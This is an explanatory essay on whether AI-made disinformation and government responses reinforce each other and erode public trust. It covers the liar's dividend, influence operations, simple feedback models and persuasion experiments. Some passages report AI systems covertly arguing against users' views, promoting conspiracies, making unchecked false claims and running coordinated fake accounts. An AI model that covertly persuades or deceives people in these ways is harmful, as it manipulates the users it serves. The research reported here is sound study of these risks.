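# How AI-driven disinformation and state responses can reinforce each other and erode shared trust in information

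## The loop and its parts

Disinformation is content that someone spreads knowing it is false or misleading. Governments, parties and hired firms used it long before generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. Generative AI has made disinformation easier to produce, and governments have responded with warnings, rebuttals, bans, prosecutions and campaigns of their own. Some writers suspect that disinformation and these responses reinforce each other through public distrust. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026), a security briefing, describes the current crisis of trust as both a result of information operations and an aid to them, and *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) refers to a "vicious cycle". No study has yet traced the whole cycle.

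A hypothetical case shows one turn of the loop. Two weeks before an election, an anonymous account posts a video in which the interior minister tells police chiefs to lose the ballot boxes from three opposition districts. A foreign contractor fabricated the video with AI. The ministry denies it within hours and warns citizens not to trust political videos. The clip keeps spreading, so the government orders platforms to delete it and blocks two websites that carry it, one of them a real newspaper reporting on the forgery. A month later, a passer-by films the same minister taking an envelope of cash from a builder. The minister falsely calls this genuine video another deepfake, a realistic AI imitation of a real person. Many people believe him because his ministry had told them not to trust political videos. Others remember the blocked newspaper and no longer believe anything the ministry says.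 Both groups may then be easier for the maker of the next fake to manipulate.

### Terms

Disinformation is false content spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false content whatever the motive of the person sharing it. *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) makes this distinction, as does most of the field. A story can start as disinformation and become misinformation when people who believe it pass it on. In 2023 DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet, published an invented report that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people repeated the story on social media, including members of the US Congress. The operators knew it was false, but most of the people who repeated it presumably did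 not. In this method, which researchers call narrative laundering, an operator plants an invented story and passes it through intermediaries until real people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what a public believes, discusses or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Much of its material may be true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute with an Israeli address that people in Russia promoted in posts they wrote with ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used real scholarship to lend credibility to their own "sovereignty index", which portrayed Russia favorably.

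A counter-narrative is a message meant to rebut or displace an opponent's story. It can be honest, like the minister's denial of the ballot video, or dishonest, like his denial of the bribery video. Attribution means publicly stating who is behind an influence operation and presenting the evidence. The US Justice Department did this in September 2024, when it published internal papers from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of newspapers such as the *Washington Post* and planted a false story in each copy.

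Some distrust is healthy, so we need to distinguish general scepticism from discernment. General scepticism is lower belief in all information, true or false. Discernment is the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Suppose people rate the credibility of true stories at 70 out of 100 on average and false stories at 40, so discernment is 30. After a public warning, the scores fall to 60 and 30. Discernment is still 30, so people are no better at telling true from false, and they now believe less of everything. Measuring only the false stories would make the warning look like a success. If the scores had instead fallen to 68 and 20, discernment would have risen to 48. Farooq and de Vreese summarise an experiment in which Canadian adults watched a short video about AI-made political disinformation and then found both disinformation and real news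 less credible.

### What generative AI changes and what it leaves alone

Producing disinformation in large volumes used to take many people. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces a week at the height of its work on the 2016 US election. That is two or three pieces per person per week, from staff who also had 470 pages, accounts and groups to fill. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to write for about 70 invented news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic traced all of them to a single operator account.

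DC Weekly offers a cleaner comparison because Wack and colleagues could observe the same outlet before and after it adopted AI in September 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. The range of topics widened, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. The researchers could not see how the change affected the operators' costs, and they could not rule out that something else inside the organisation changed at the same time. Before AI, the site copied other outlets' articles word for word, which cost little but tied it to a few fiercely partisan sources whose slant already suited it. With AI, the operators could take an ordinary Fox News report, or a Russian-language one, and have it rewritten in English with cynicism added, so they gained an inexpensive way to slant articles as much as to produce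 them.

Realistic AI video has fooled people who might be expected to check it. The Soufan Center reports that in December 2025 an African leader mistook an AI-made video of a military coup in France for real footage and sent it to President Emmanuel Macron. Automated accounts have also improved. Anthropic found a Turkish company running about a thousand fake accounts on X, aimed at Malaysian voters, with software that made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before the company put it to use. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) predicts groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate among themselves and adapt to the replies they get, with little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) finds no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running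 influence operations at scale.

None of this guarantees an audience. Schroeder and colleagues note that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A decade later, Anthropic reports that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement. The material reached the most people where state radio and television carried it. The low engagement is partly due to Anthropic detecting operations while they were still producing content and shutting several down before they could build a following. But OpenAI also saw low view counts on posts from the Russian campaign it reported. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they change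 public opinion.

Campaigns that do find an audience tend to reach it through people who already have one. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracked 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Zelenskyy. The Russian operators used social media influencers to spread each story in communities inclined to believe it. In the week after a story appeared, it made up, on average, about 8 per cent of what people on X wrote about Zelenskyy. Linvill thinks the operators want to change what people talk about and care little whether they change anyone's mind. This matters for the loop because a government may react to a widely discussed story before it knows whether anyone believed it.

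### Five kinds of state response

A state response is anything a government does about real or alleged disinformation. This includes a ministry branding an accurate report as disinformation and having it removed. An account closure by OpenAI or Anthropic is a company's decision rather than a state response, even if it has similar effects.

The mildest responses are warnings and attribution, which don't force anyone to do anything. But they repeat the false story, or at least alert people that someone is spreading one. Rebuttal and media education engage more with the content. In a rebuttal, officials answer a particular claim, while in media education, schools and public broadcasters teach people how to judge claims in general. Both depend on people trusting the officials, schools or broadcasters involved.

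Removal orders and laws rely on compulsion. In *Deep Fakes*, an early survey of the legal options, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) opposed a flat ban on deepfakes because it would catch parody and harmless editing. They also warned that enforcement could become politicised, with prosecutors going after unpopular views, because a forger's intent is so often unclear. The same worry is greater for electoral or criminal sanctions, where a state jails a person, disqualifies a candidate or sets aside a vote. Schroeder and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which people doubt courts and electoral commissions so deeply that postponing an election starts to look reasonable.

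The last part is the state's own campaigns, open or covert. Chesney and Citron's survey of possible responses to deepfakes includes military and covert action. A government can also make it harder to tell real images from fake ones without running a campaign. The Soufan Center observes that the White House and several US agencies have begun using AI-generated or AI-altered images, often without disclosing it. This makes it harder for those officials to warn the public about AI images.

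Disinformation does not always lead governments to intervene more. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) for early November lists European Union guidelines on protecting elections under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It also lists a Polish veto relating to that act and American attacks on counter-disinformation work. Jackson remarks that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

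### The four links

The suspected loop has four links:

1. False content, or fear of it, changes what people believe, talk about or doubt.
2. The state responds.
3. The response lowers trust.
4. Lower trust helps the next campaign or the next false denial, or it provokes a heavier response.

The best-known argument about how a response could backfire comes from Chesney and Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend" in an article they first drafted in July 2018. The dividend is the benefit someone gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. They reason that because deepfakes exist, officials and teachers warn people that convincing video can be false. A person caught on a genuine video can then appeal to that lesson, and the better the public has learned it, the more plausible the appeal. The dividend therefore flows "in proportion to success in educating the public". The denial can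 work even if nobody has made a fake of that person, because people have heard that such fakes are possible. Those who accept the denial then treat the genuine recording as what researchers call a perceived deepfake.

This was a prediction, and the tactic itself is older than good deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues recall that in 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos. They also separate two ways in which such a denial could pay. One is informational uncertainty: people no longer know what to believe, so they hold the scandal against the politician less. The other is oppositional rallying, where the politician blames enemies and a hostile press, and supporters close ranks. Only informational uncertainty needs a public that has lost its bearings. If false denials work mainly by rallying supporters,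 they could succeed in a country where no warning had ever lowered anyone's trust, and their success would be poor evidence for the loop. (When Schiff and colleagues measured the dividend, they found it mostly for written reports of scandals and hardly at all for video.)

The loop can also bypass public trust. *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024) discusses leaked files from the Russian contractor behind Doppelganger. The contractor's staff had compiled a list of 163 press reports about their work, and they boasted of the exposure to their Kremlin funders, sometimes before giving any figures on what they had done. Rid, a historian of disinformation, describes a feedback loop in which fear of a huge threat helps to create one. Attribution seems to have helped the contractor sell its services, regardless of what German or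 American readers made of it.

In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more of the same change. For example, a microphone too near its own loudspeaker picks up the speaker's sound, which is amplified again and grows into a howl. In a balancing loop, a change causes another that offsets it, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) gives one reason to expect reinforcement. It treats trust as a shared stock, like the fish in a sea, that everyone's careless consumption of information depletes and that does not refill by itself. As the stock falls, reliable information takes more effort to use.

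Schroeder and colleagues are alarmed, but they also point to growing public scepticism towards unverified content and renewed demand for accountable journalism. Chesney and Citron open with a forgery that did limited damage. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that she appeared to tear up the US Constitution. The original, which shows her tearing up a shooting target, was already in wide circulation and reporters were paying attention, so the fake was quickly debunked, though many people still believed it.

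Lower trust makes false denials more effective but false claims less effective. People who doubt every video are more likely to believe a minister who denies a real one, and less likely to be fooled by a contractor's fake. The definitions alone don't determine which effect is larger, and the answer may well differ between a country where the main danger is a lying official and one where it is a foreign forger.

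### Three tests

Showing that the loop exists requires evidence that isolates each step, and the steps have to fit together. "Trust" can mean trust in ministers, in newspapers or in recordings. If a ban lowers trust in ministers but false denials depend on distrust of recordings, evidence for both steps doesn't show that the first leads to the second.

The evidence for the loop's four links comes from four different countries, so it does not show a full round happening in one place. The Canadians who watched the video about AI disinformation are not the people who will decide whether to believe a Malaysian politician. Even within one country, the citizens angered by a ban may not be the ones the next campaign reaches. A full round is also hard to observe because a denial takes hours while a law may take years, so a month-long study can miss a round that is really happening.

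A loop is a spiral only if each round leaves a larger disturbance than the one before (a loop gain above 1). In a loop that fades, a campaign might provoke a clumsy response that reduces trust somewhat, and the lost trust might make the next campaign slightly more effective than it would have been, but the disturbance dies away after a round or two.

Showing that trends rise together is not enough to meet any of these tests. Suppose that over ten years, known influence operations, laws against disinformation and distrust of the news all increase. Some other factor could drive all three. Schroeder and colleagues name domestic political elites as major drivers of disinformation, and they trace the strain on public life to decades of technological disruption and democratic backsliding, most of which came before generative AI. A war or a bitterly divisive leader could also drive all three trends.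 Causation could also run only one way, if distrust attracts campaigns but the campaigns don't increase distrust.

Counts of disinformation operations include only those that somebody found, so a government or company that hires more investigators will record more operations even if the true number stays flat. A new criminal offence also produces prosecutions where there were none. Both increases would look like escalation on a chart.

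Better evidence comes from the order of events and from cases where one link in the loop is interrupted. Suppose a court strikes down a content-removal law for reasons unrelated to disinformation. If distrust then grows more slowly than in a similar country that kept its law, it becomes more credible that the state response was adding to distrust, and less credible if distrust grows at the same pace in both. Flat trends can also mislead. A good thermostat keeps a house at nearly the same temperature while the boiler works hard all winter, so someone comparing the two records might conclude that the boiler doesn't affect the temperature. Similarly, a country where trust holds steady under constant attack may have been lucky, or it may have a balancing loop that offsets the attacks.

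## Theoretical models of when the loop grows or fades

The simplest model of the loop follows one number, the level of distrust D, from each round to the next:

D(t+1) = gD(t) + s

Here s is the distrust that new disinformation adds in each round, and g is the loop gain, the product of the strengths of the four links. Suppose one point of distrust makes the next campaign reach 0.8 points further (link 4), each point of reach shifts belief or talk by one point (link 1), each point of shift prompts 1.25 points of state response (link 2), and each point of response lowers trust by half a point (link 3). Then g = 0.8 × 1 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured all four strengths in one place.

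Suppose s = 4 and there is no distrust at the start. At g = 0.5, distrust rises to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 over the first four rounds and approaches 8, which is s/(1 − g). At g = 1.1, it rises to 4, 8.4 and 13.2 over the first three rounds, passes 60 in the tenth and grows without limit. A real survey scale has a maximum, so actual distrust would eventually have to level off.

Because the strengths multiply, one weak link is enough to stop the loop. If the state's response leaves trust unchanged, g is zero and distrust stays at 4. If the response raises trust, g is negative and the loop becomes a balancing one. At g = −0.5, for example, distrust rises and falls by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles at about 2.7, below the 4 that disinformation would cause alone. A gain below 1 can still be harmful, because at g = 0.95 distrust stops growing only when it reaches 80, twenty times its level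 at g = 0.

Distrust also carries over from one round to the next because people remember. Suppose 70 per cent of last round's distrust would remain even if the state did nothing, and the loop adds another 40 per cent. Distrust then grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, although it would fade if the loop acted alone. A researcher who fitted the formula to yearly surveys would find the factor of 1.1 but could not tell how much of it came from memory.

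### What a denial is worth

An official who falsely denies real clips weakens his truthful denials of fake ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 clips are real and that he denies 95 of the 100 fakes. If he also denies 5 per cent of the real clips, he denies 45 real clips and 95 fakes, so the probability that a denied clip is real is 45/140, or 0.32, down from 0.90 before the denial. If he instead denies half of the real clips, he denies 450 of them and the same 95 fakes, and the probability falls only to 450/545, or 0.83. His denial then gives viewers little reason to change their minds, even when the clip really is forged.

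An official with this record gains little from lying while fakes are rare. If half of all clips are fake, he denies 250 real ones and 475 fakes, so a clip he denies has a 0.34 probability of being real. His denials then create almost as much doubt as the mostly honest official's did when fakes were rare. The effect depends on how common viewers *think* fakes are, which is why Chesney and Citron expected public warnings about fakes to increase the liar's dividend.

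Exposing an official's false denials therefore has two opposite effects. As people learn how often he lies, they become less likely to believe his next lie, which slows the loop. They also become less likely to believe his next honest rebuttal, which helps forgers. Both effects require people to find out which clips were real and to draw similar conclusions. His supporters and opponents may judge his honesty very differently, in which case his lies can keep persuading the people whose support he most needs.

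### Errors that return through AI training

Distortion can also circulate without anyone lying. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a society that learns partly from AI systems, while developers retrain those systems on what the society writes. They track two quantities, the average distortion in people's beliefs (e) and the distortion in AI output (q), both measured as distance from the truth:

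e(t+1) = m·e(t) + b·q(t)

q(t+1) = (1 − γ)·e(t) + γ·q(t)

Here m is how much distortion survives a round of human conversation, and b is how much of the AI's distortion enters people's beliefs. Both depend on the share of information people get from AI (μ) and the share of errors they check or forget each round (δ). Social networks multiply distortion by a factor α, and a regulator filters out a share κ of the AI's errors before they spread. This gives m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ). When the AI is retrained, γ is the weight on older data and 1 − γ is the weight on new social data.

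Whether errors die out depends on the spectral radius of this pair of equations, which is the factor by which distortion eventually multiplies each round. Errors fade if it is below 1, but even tiny errors grow if it is above 1. It is above 1 when m + b > 1, where m is the part of the errors that persists in society and b is the part that returns through AI. This is the same condition as for memory and the loop above. Suppose people get 30 per cent of their information from AI, checking removes 20 per cent of errors, networks amplify by 1.5 and nobody filters. Then m is 0.84 and b is 0.24, which add up to 1.08, so errors grow. The regulator would have to filter out more than a third of the AI's errors to reverse that. More frequent retraining makes errors grow faster but does not change whether they grow.

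Bos and Bosi's formula implies that AI never destabilises a society that would be stable without it, so such a society needs no filtering. They conclude instead that it needs more filtering as it relies more on AI. In the formula, the sum m + b is a weighted average of α(1 − δ), the gain of the human network by itself, and (1 − δ)(1 − κ), which is always below 1. The average can therefore exceed 1 only if the human network's gain already does. The danger in this model comes mainly from social amplification. In the unstable example, raising AI's share from 30 to 50 per cent lowers the sum to exactly 1, because AI output enters without the network's 1.5-fold amplification.

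The equations are a linear approximation that holds only when errors are small, so they can show that errors start to grow but not what level they eventually reach. They also assume that people check information at a constant rate, however unreliable it becomes. In networks where people mostly talk to others like themselves, pockets of error last longer, but the point at which errors begin to grow does not change. Errors that start among a few very influential sources have a larger effect, so filtering those sources is the best use of a limited budget.

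### Who pays for true information

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, ask why anyone would produce true news when lies cost less. In their model, producers earn money from visits, and a lie costs a fraction θ of what a true item costs to produce. A share ω of consumers spot every lie and ignore it, while the rest cannot tell lies from true news. If both groups value news equally, the condition for a market without lies simplifies to ω + θ > 1, which means that enough people must be able to spot lies or lies must be expensive enough to produce.

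Below that line, the share of lies can rise quickly. If half of consumers spot lies and attention grows with the square root of the amount of news, as in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustrations, nobody produces lies at θ = 0.6, but lies make up 56 per cent of new items at θ = 0.4 and 94 per cent at θ = 0.2. AI plausibly lowers θ. Its effect on ω could go either way because it helps both people who hide lies and people who look for them, though Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect the hiders to gain more.

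However, a balancing loop holds the share of lies at one level for given values of ω and θ. When lies are plentiful, true items are scarce and attract more attention from people who can recognise them, so producers switch back to the truth.

The total amount of true information is less secure. Producing news requires existing knowledge, so production costs rise steeply when little is left. In the model, the amount of information returns to a healthy level after a small shock, but below a tipping point it slides towards zero. AI systems that answer questions without sending readers to the source reduce producers' income and make a collapse easier. The AI systems' errors currently slow this down, because users still check the originals. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) finds a similar danger even when all content is true and all answers are accurate. Fewer visits leave search engines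 with less evidence about which sources are good, so search gets worse and people turn to AI even more.

If the loop between disinformation and state responses has a tipping point, its gain can be below 1 in ordinary years and above 1 after a large shock. A government could contribute to that shock by blocking real newspapers while fighting a forgery. No one knows how close any country is to such a point. The economist Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, notes that without calibrated simulations readers can't judge how large the effects are or which of them matter most. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also leave out reputation, so lying doesn't reduce producers' future earnings in their model. They acknowledge that this omission might be important and cite a field experiment in which worry about AI fakes increased demand for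 the most trusted outlets.

### Regulators, AI firms and users

Governments make choices of their own in a three-party game by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*. AI firms produce true or false information, users adopt it or ignore it, and regulators act or stand aside. Each strategy spreads while it pays better than its group's average. In the good outcome, firms produce true information, users adopt it and regulators regulate. It is stable if three conditions hold:

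- For firms, the reward for compliance, the fine for falsehood, the reputation they would lose and their market income together exceed the cost of producing true information.
- For users, the value of true information plus the loss from going without it exceeds the cost of using it.
- For regulators, the gains from acting plus the losses from standing aside exceed the cost of regulation.

In one set of simulations, true information costs 10 to produce, market income is 3 and the loss of reputation is 3. With a reward of 2 and a fine of 2, every starting point led to a bad outcome in which regulators keep regulating, firms keep producing falsehoods and users stay away. With a fine of 20, the system reached the good outcome. When the reward and fine add up to between 4 and 10, both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on the starting point. A country that starts with few honest firms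 and few willing users could then remain in the bad outcome under rules that would have worked elsewhere.

The game lacks link 3, which is a serious gap in a model of the loop. Regulators never punish a true report, and their actions affect users' trust in information only through the firms' behaviour. Their incentive to regulate rises slightly when firms are truthful and users adopt the results, which is the opposite of how a state reacting to disinformation would behave. The other two models also lack link 3. Bos and Bosi's filter removes errors without upsetting anyone, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model has no government that could lose the public's trust. So none of these models can show whether state responses make the problem worse.

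### Common knowledge and the security dilemma

In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier give an account of how responses backfire. They treat a political system as an information system with its own weak points. Common political knowledge is what people broadly agree on, such as how votes are counted. Contested political knowledge is what they disagree about, such as tax policy. A stable democracy has common knowledge about who the parties are and how elections work, while who will govern next stays contested. In a stable autocracy, who is in charge is common knowledge, but nobody knows how much support an opposition would have.

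The same technique can therefore strengthen an autocracy and weaken a democracy. Flooding public debate with fake voices keeps an autocrat's opponents from finding each other, but in a democracy it leaves citizens unsure what their neighbours think. An open internet has the opposite effects. In Tunisia before the Arab Spring, the government made everyone profess support, so citizens could not tell how many others hated the regime until people began to say so on Facebook.

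Their follow-up, *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Information Attacks* (2019), distinguishes flooding from confidence attacks, which aim to make people reject the results of elections, censuses or public consultations. It treats confidence attacks as the more serious danger. A confidence attack can succeed without changing any votes, and an official who exaggerates the threat can help it succeed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, millions of them apparently fake. People inside the agency said that the comment system had also suffered a cyberattack. That claim, later discredited, further damaged confidence in the system.

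But link 3 can also have the opposite sign. Farrell and Schneier recommend permanent paper ballots and random audits, which make elections harder to rig and give voters a visible reason to trust the count. They also advise governments to accompany any warning with a solution that the public can understand. On this theory, the sign depends on the kind of response, so a country could have a reinforcing loop under one policy and a balancing loop under another.

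Governments also react to each other. In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which then arms itself, leaving both less safe. In *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), Farrell and Schneier observe that countries like Russia see Western promotion of an open internet as "a knife at their throats". If Moscow responds with a covert campaign, and Western governments respond to that with more broadcasting, sanctions or covert work of their own, each side may sincerely believe it is defending itself. Suppose each side answers every move with one 1.2 times as large. The gain over a full exchange is then 1.44, and the conflict escalates. If each response is only 0.8 times as large as the move before it, the gain is 0.64 and the conflict dies down.

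This version of the loop can occur without any change in public trust if governments misread each other. But a government may instead run campaigns because it wants to weaken its opponent whatever the opponent does, in which case restraint would not reduce the attacks. The loop could also occur within a country, if an opposition party sees a new unit for countering foreign disinformation as a weapon aimed at itself.

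### The argument about AI swarms

People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it. Suppose eleven people judge a claim independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time, so it is sensible to give weight to a crowd. If one operator runs all eleven accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than that operator's word, but it looks the same from outside. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus, and it is central to their warning about AI swarms. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but a swarm can give each account its own style and timing. It can also test many versions of a message to see which spreads best.

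Their argument connects to the loop through what happens after a swarm is discovered. Some operators may welcome exposure, because news of manipulation can cause as much confusion as successful manipulation. Users start accusing real people of being bots. Some withdraw into private groups, and others listen only to celebrities and verified accounts, so ordinary citizens lose influence. This part of the theory is hard to test, because a hidden swarm and an exposed one both count as successes for the attacker.

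State responses carry their own risks. Schroeder and colleagues favour detectors that look for coordination between accounts, so that no official has to rule on what is true. But a swarm of AI accounts can learn to imitate a protest movement, and a detector designed to catch it may also flag real protesters. Schroeder and colleagues consider government-run AI agents that post counter-narratives perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use them to suppress dissent and too many of them would drown out human voices. They would allow such agents only in response to verified manipulation, with clear labels and independent oversight.

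They also find that platforms have a commercial reason to slow the loop, since platforms lose money if users leave in disgust. But platforms would probably intervene only enough to keep people engaged.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect autonomous swarms to be preceded by mixed teams, in which people supply local knowledge and credibility and AI supplies volume and translation. The paper also shows why a swarm's reach is hard to predict. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36 per cent of people used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide, which limits how many people a swarm can reach directly. Yet those online include many journalists, officials and teachers whose posts feed radio talk shows, so a false story can reach radio listeners while its correction stays online.

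### Why the loop may fade

The opposing theory starts from people's limited attention. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) consider it overblown to fear that generative AI will increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of misinformation. More misinformation does not attract more readers if people already have all they want, because extra items compete for the same minutes. Higher quality can even be a drawback, since a polished video may look less authentic than a shaky one. According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, AI hardly improves the systems that deliver tailored messages to particular people, and most recipients pay little attention to such messages anyway.

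Publishing more brings diminishing returns if readership grows with the square root of output, because an operator who publishes a hundred times as much gains only ten times the readers. Operators also reach the most receptive people first. Audiences that grow wary may turn to outlets they already trust. Diminishing returns and wariness both reduce the gain, g, as distrust rises. If g starts at 1.1 but falls by 0.01 for every point of distrust, and s = 4, distrust settles at about 26 instead of growing without limit. Rapid early growth would therefore not prove that a spiral was under way.

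In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the large effects people had predicted did not appear in 2024, a year of many elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. That is good evidence against the strongest forecasts, but it concerns the AI systems and campaigns of 2024, and election outcomes are a poor measure of slow changes in trust. The 2023 argument that personalised AI persuasion was unproven has also held up less well than the one about attention, since Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. But participants in a laboratory have agreed to read the messages, while an operator still has to get the attention of people scrolling past.

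The sceptics' case is strongest against the usual form of link 1, in which false content persuades people, and weaker against a loop driven by fear. If ministers overestimate a campaign that almost nobody saw and respond with bans or alarming warnings, they can lose trust without preventing any harm. The weaker the threat, the more wasteful such a response would be, and most of the damage would come from links 2 and 3.

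### What data could refute

Almost every theory here is consistent with falling trust, so a decline in trust alone can't show which ones are right. The swarm argument and the sceptics' argument conflict directly over what happens when output rises steeply. The other theories make predictions about separate links in the loop, so several could be right at once.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
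|---|---|---|
| Loop with a gain above 1 | Campaigns of equal size do more damage each time | Equal campaigns do equal or shrinking damage, or distrust grows just as fast after a court or government removes one link |
| Bayesian denial | Once people learn that an official lied about real footage, his later true denials also persuade them less | People who know of the lie believe his next denial as readily as before |
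| Bos and Bosi | Distortion in society passes into AI systems retrained on social data | Systems retrained on more distorted social data, without extra filtering, stay as accurate as before |
| Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet | Cheaper lies take a larger share of new content, and fewer visits mean less original reporting | Lies get cheaper and no easier to spot, but their share stays flat |
| Li and colleagues | Rewards and fines change firms' long-run behaviour only above a threshold | Falsehood falls steadily with each small increase in fines |
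| Farrell and Schneier | Exaggerated warnings about elections lower confidence in the count, and visible safeguards raise it | Confidence does not respond to either |
| Security dilemma | Covert campaigns increase after a rival's defensive moves and ease when the rival holds back | Campaigns follow the attacker's own wars and elections, whatever the rival does |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Varied, coordinated AI accounts change what people think others believe | People exposed to such accounts judge public opinion as accurately as people who were not |
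| Simon and Altay | A large rise in AI-made falsehood brings little extra influence on voters | Genuine readership and changes in opinion rise roughly in step with output |

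## Experiments on fake content and false denials

Experiments have settled part of the dispute over link 1 by showing that AI can change people's political opinions in conversation, and does so better than skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI system, and rate it again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a group that chatted about something non-political, ordinary online workers moved ratings 4.7 points towards the position they were arguing for, professional canvassers 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) 8.3, and AI about 13.

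The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants rarely noticed when a partner told them falsehoods. An operator may therefore lose little persuasiveness by letting AI invent facts, although the researchers did not assign false claims at random.

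In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People whom the AI persuaded to believe the theory rated it as more informative than the others did, and came away trusting AI more.

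Other results from the same experiments are less alarming. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy than when it argued for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the AI that argued against the theory changed what they wrote, while the AI that promoted it had little effect. This matters for narrative laundering, which needs people to repeat a story, not just believe it. Instructing the AI to be accurate also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them, although an operator can choose a different model.

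Most of the persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a comparison group gave, while professional fundraisers persuaded people to give 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision some months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also finds sizeable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues caution that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be a poor guide to its effect on action.

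### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to those of a real covert campaign, which usually can't get a voter to debate for 14 minutes. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

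This doesn't mean that secrecy makes an argument weaker, because the groups probably differed greatly in how much argument they met. Few people bring up economic policy with a chatbot every day. Secrecy may even help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people who first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade them and quoting its instructions changed their minds less than people who saw no card. A simpler label made little difference. Covert operators still have difficulty because few people will start the long, focused conversations that persuade, and the occasional passing remarks that reach more people hardly change their minds.

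If a campaign draws one voter in 200 into a conversation that moves that voter by 13 points, average opinion in the electorate moves by 0.065 points. If the effect fades as Hackenburg and colleagues found, less than 0.01 points remain after ten months. A campaign could have more effect by concentrating on a close district in the week before a vote.

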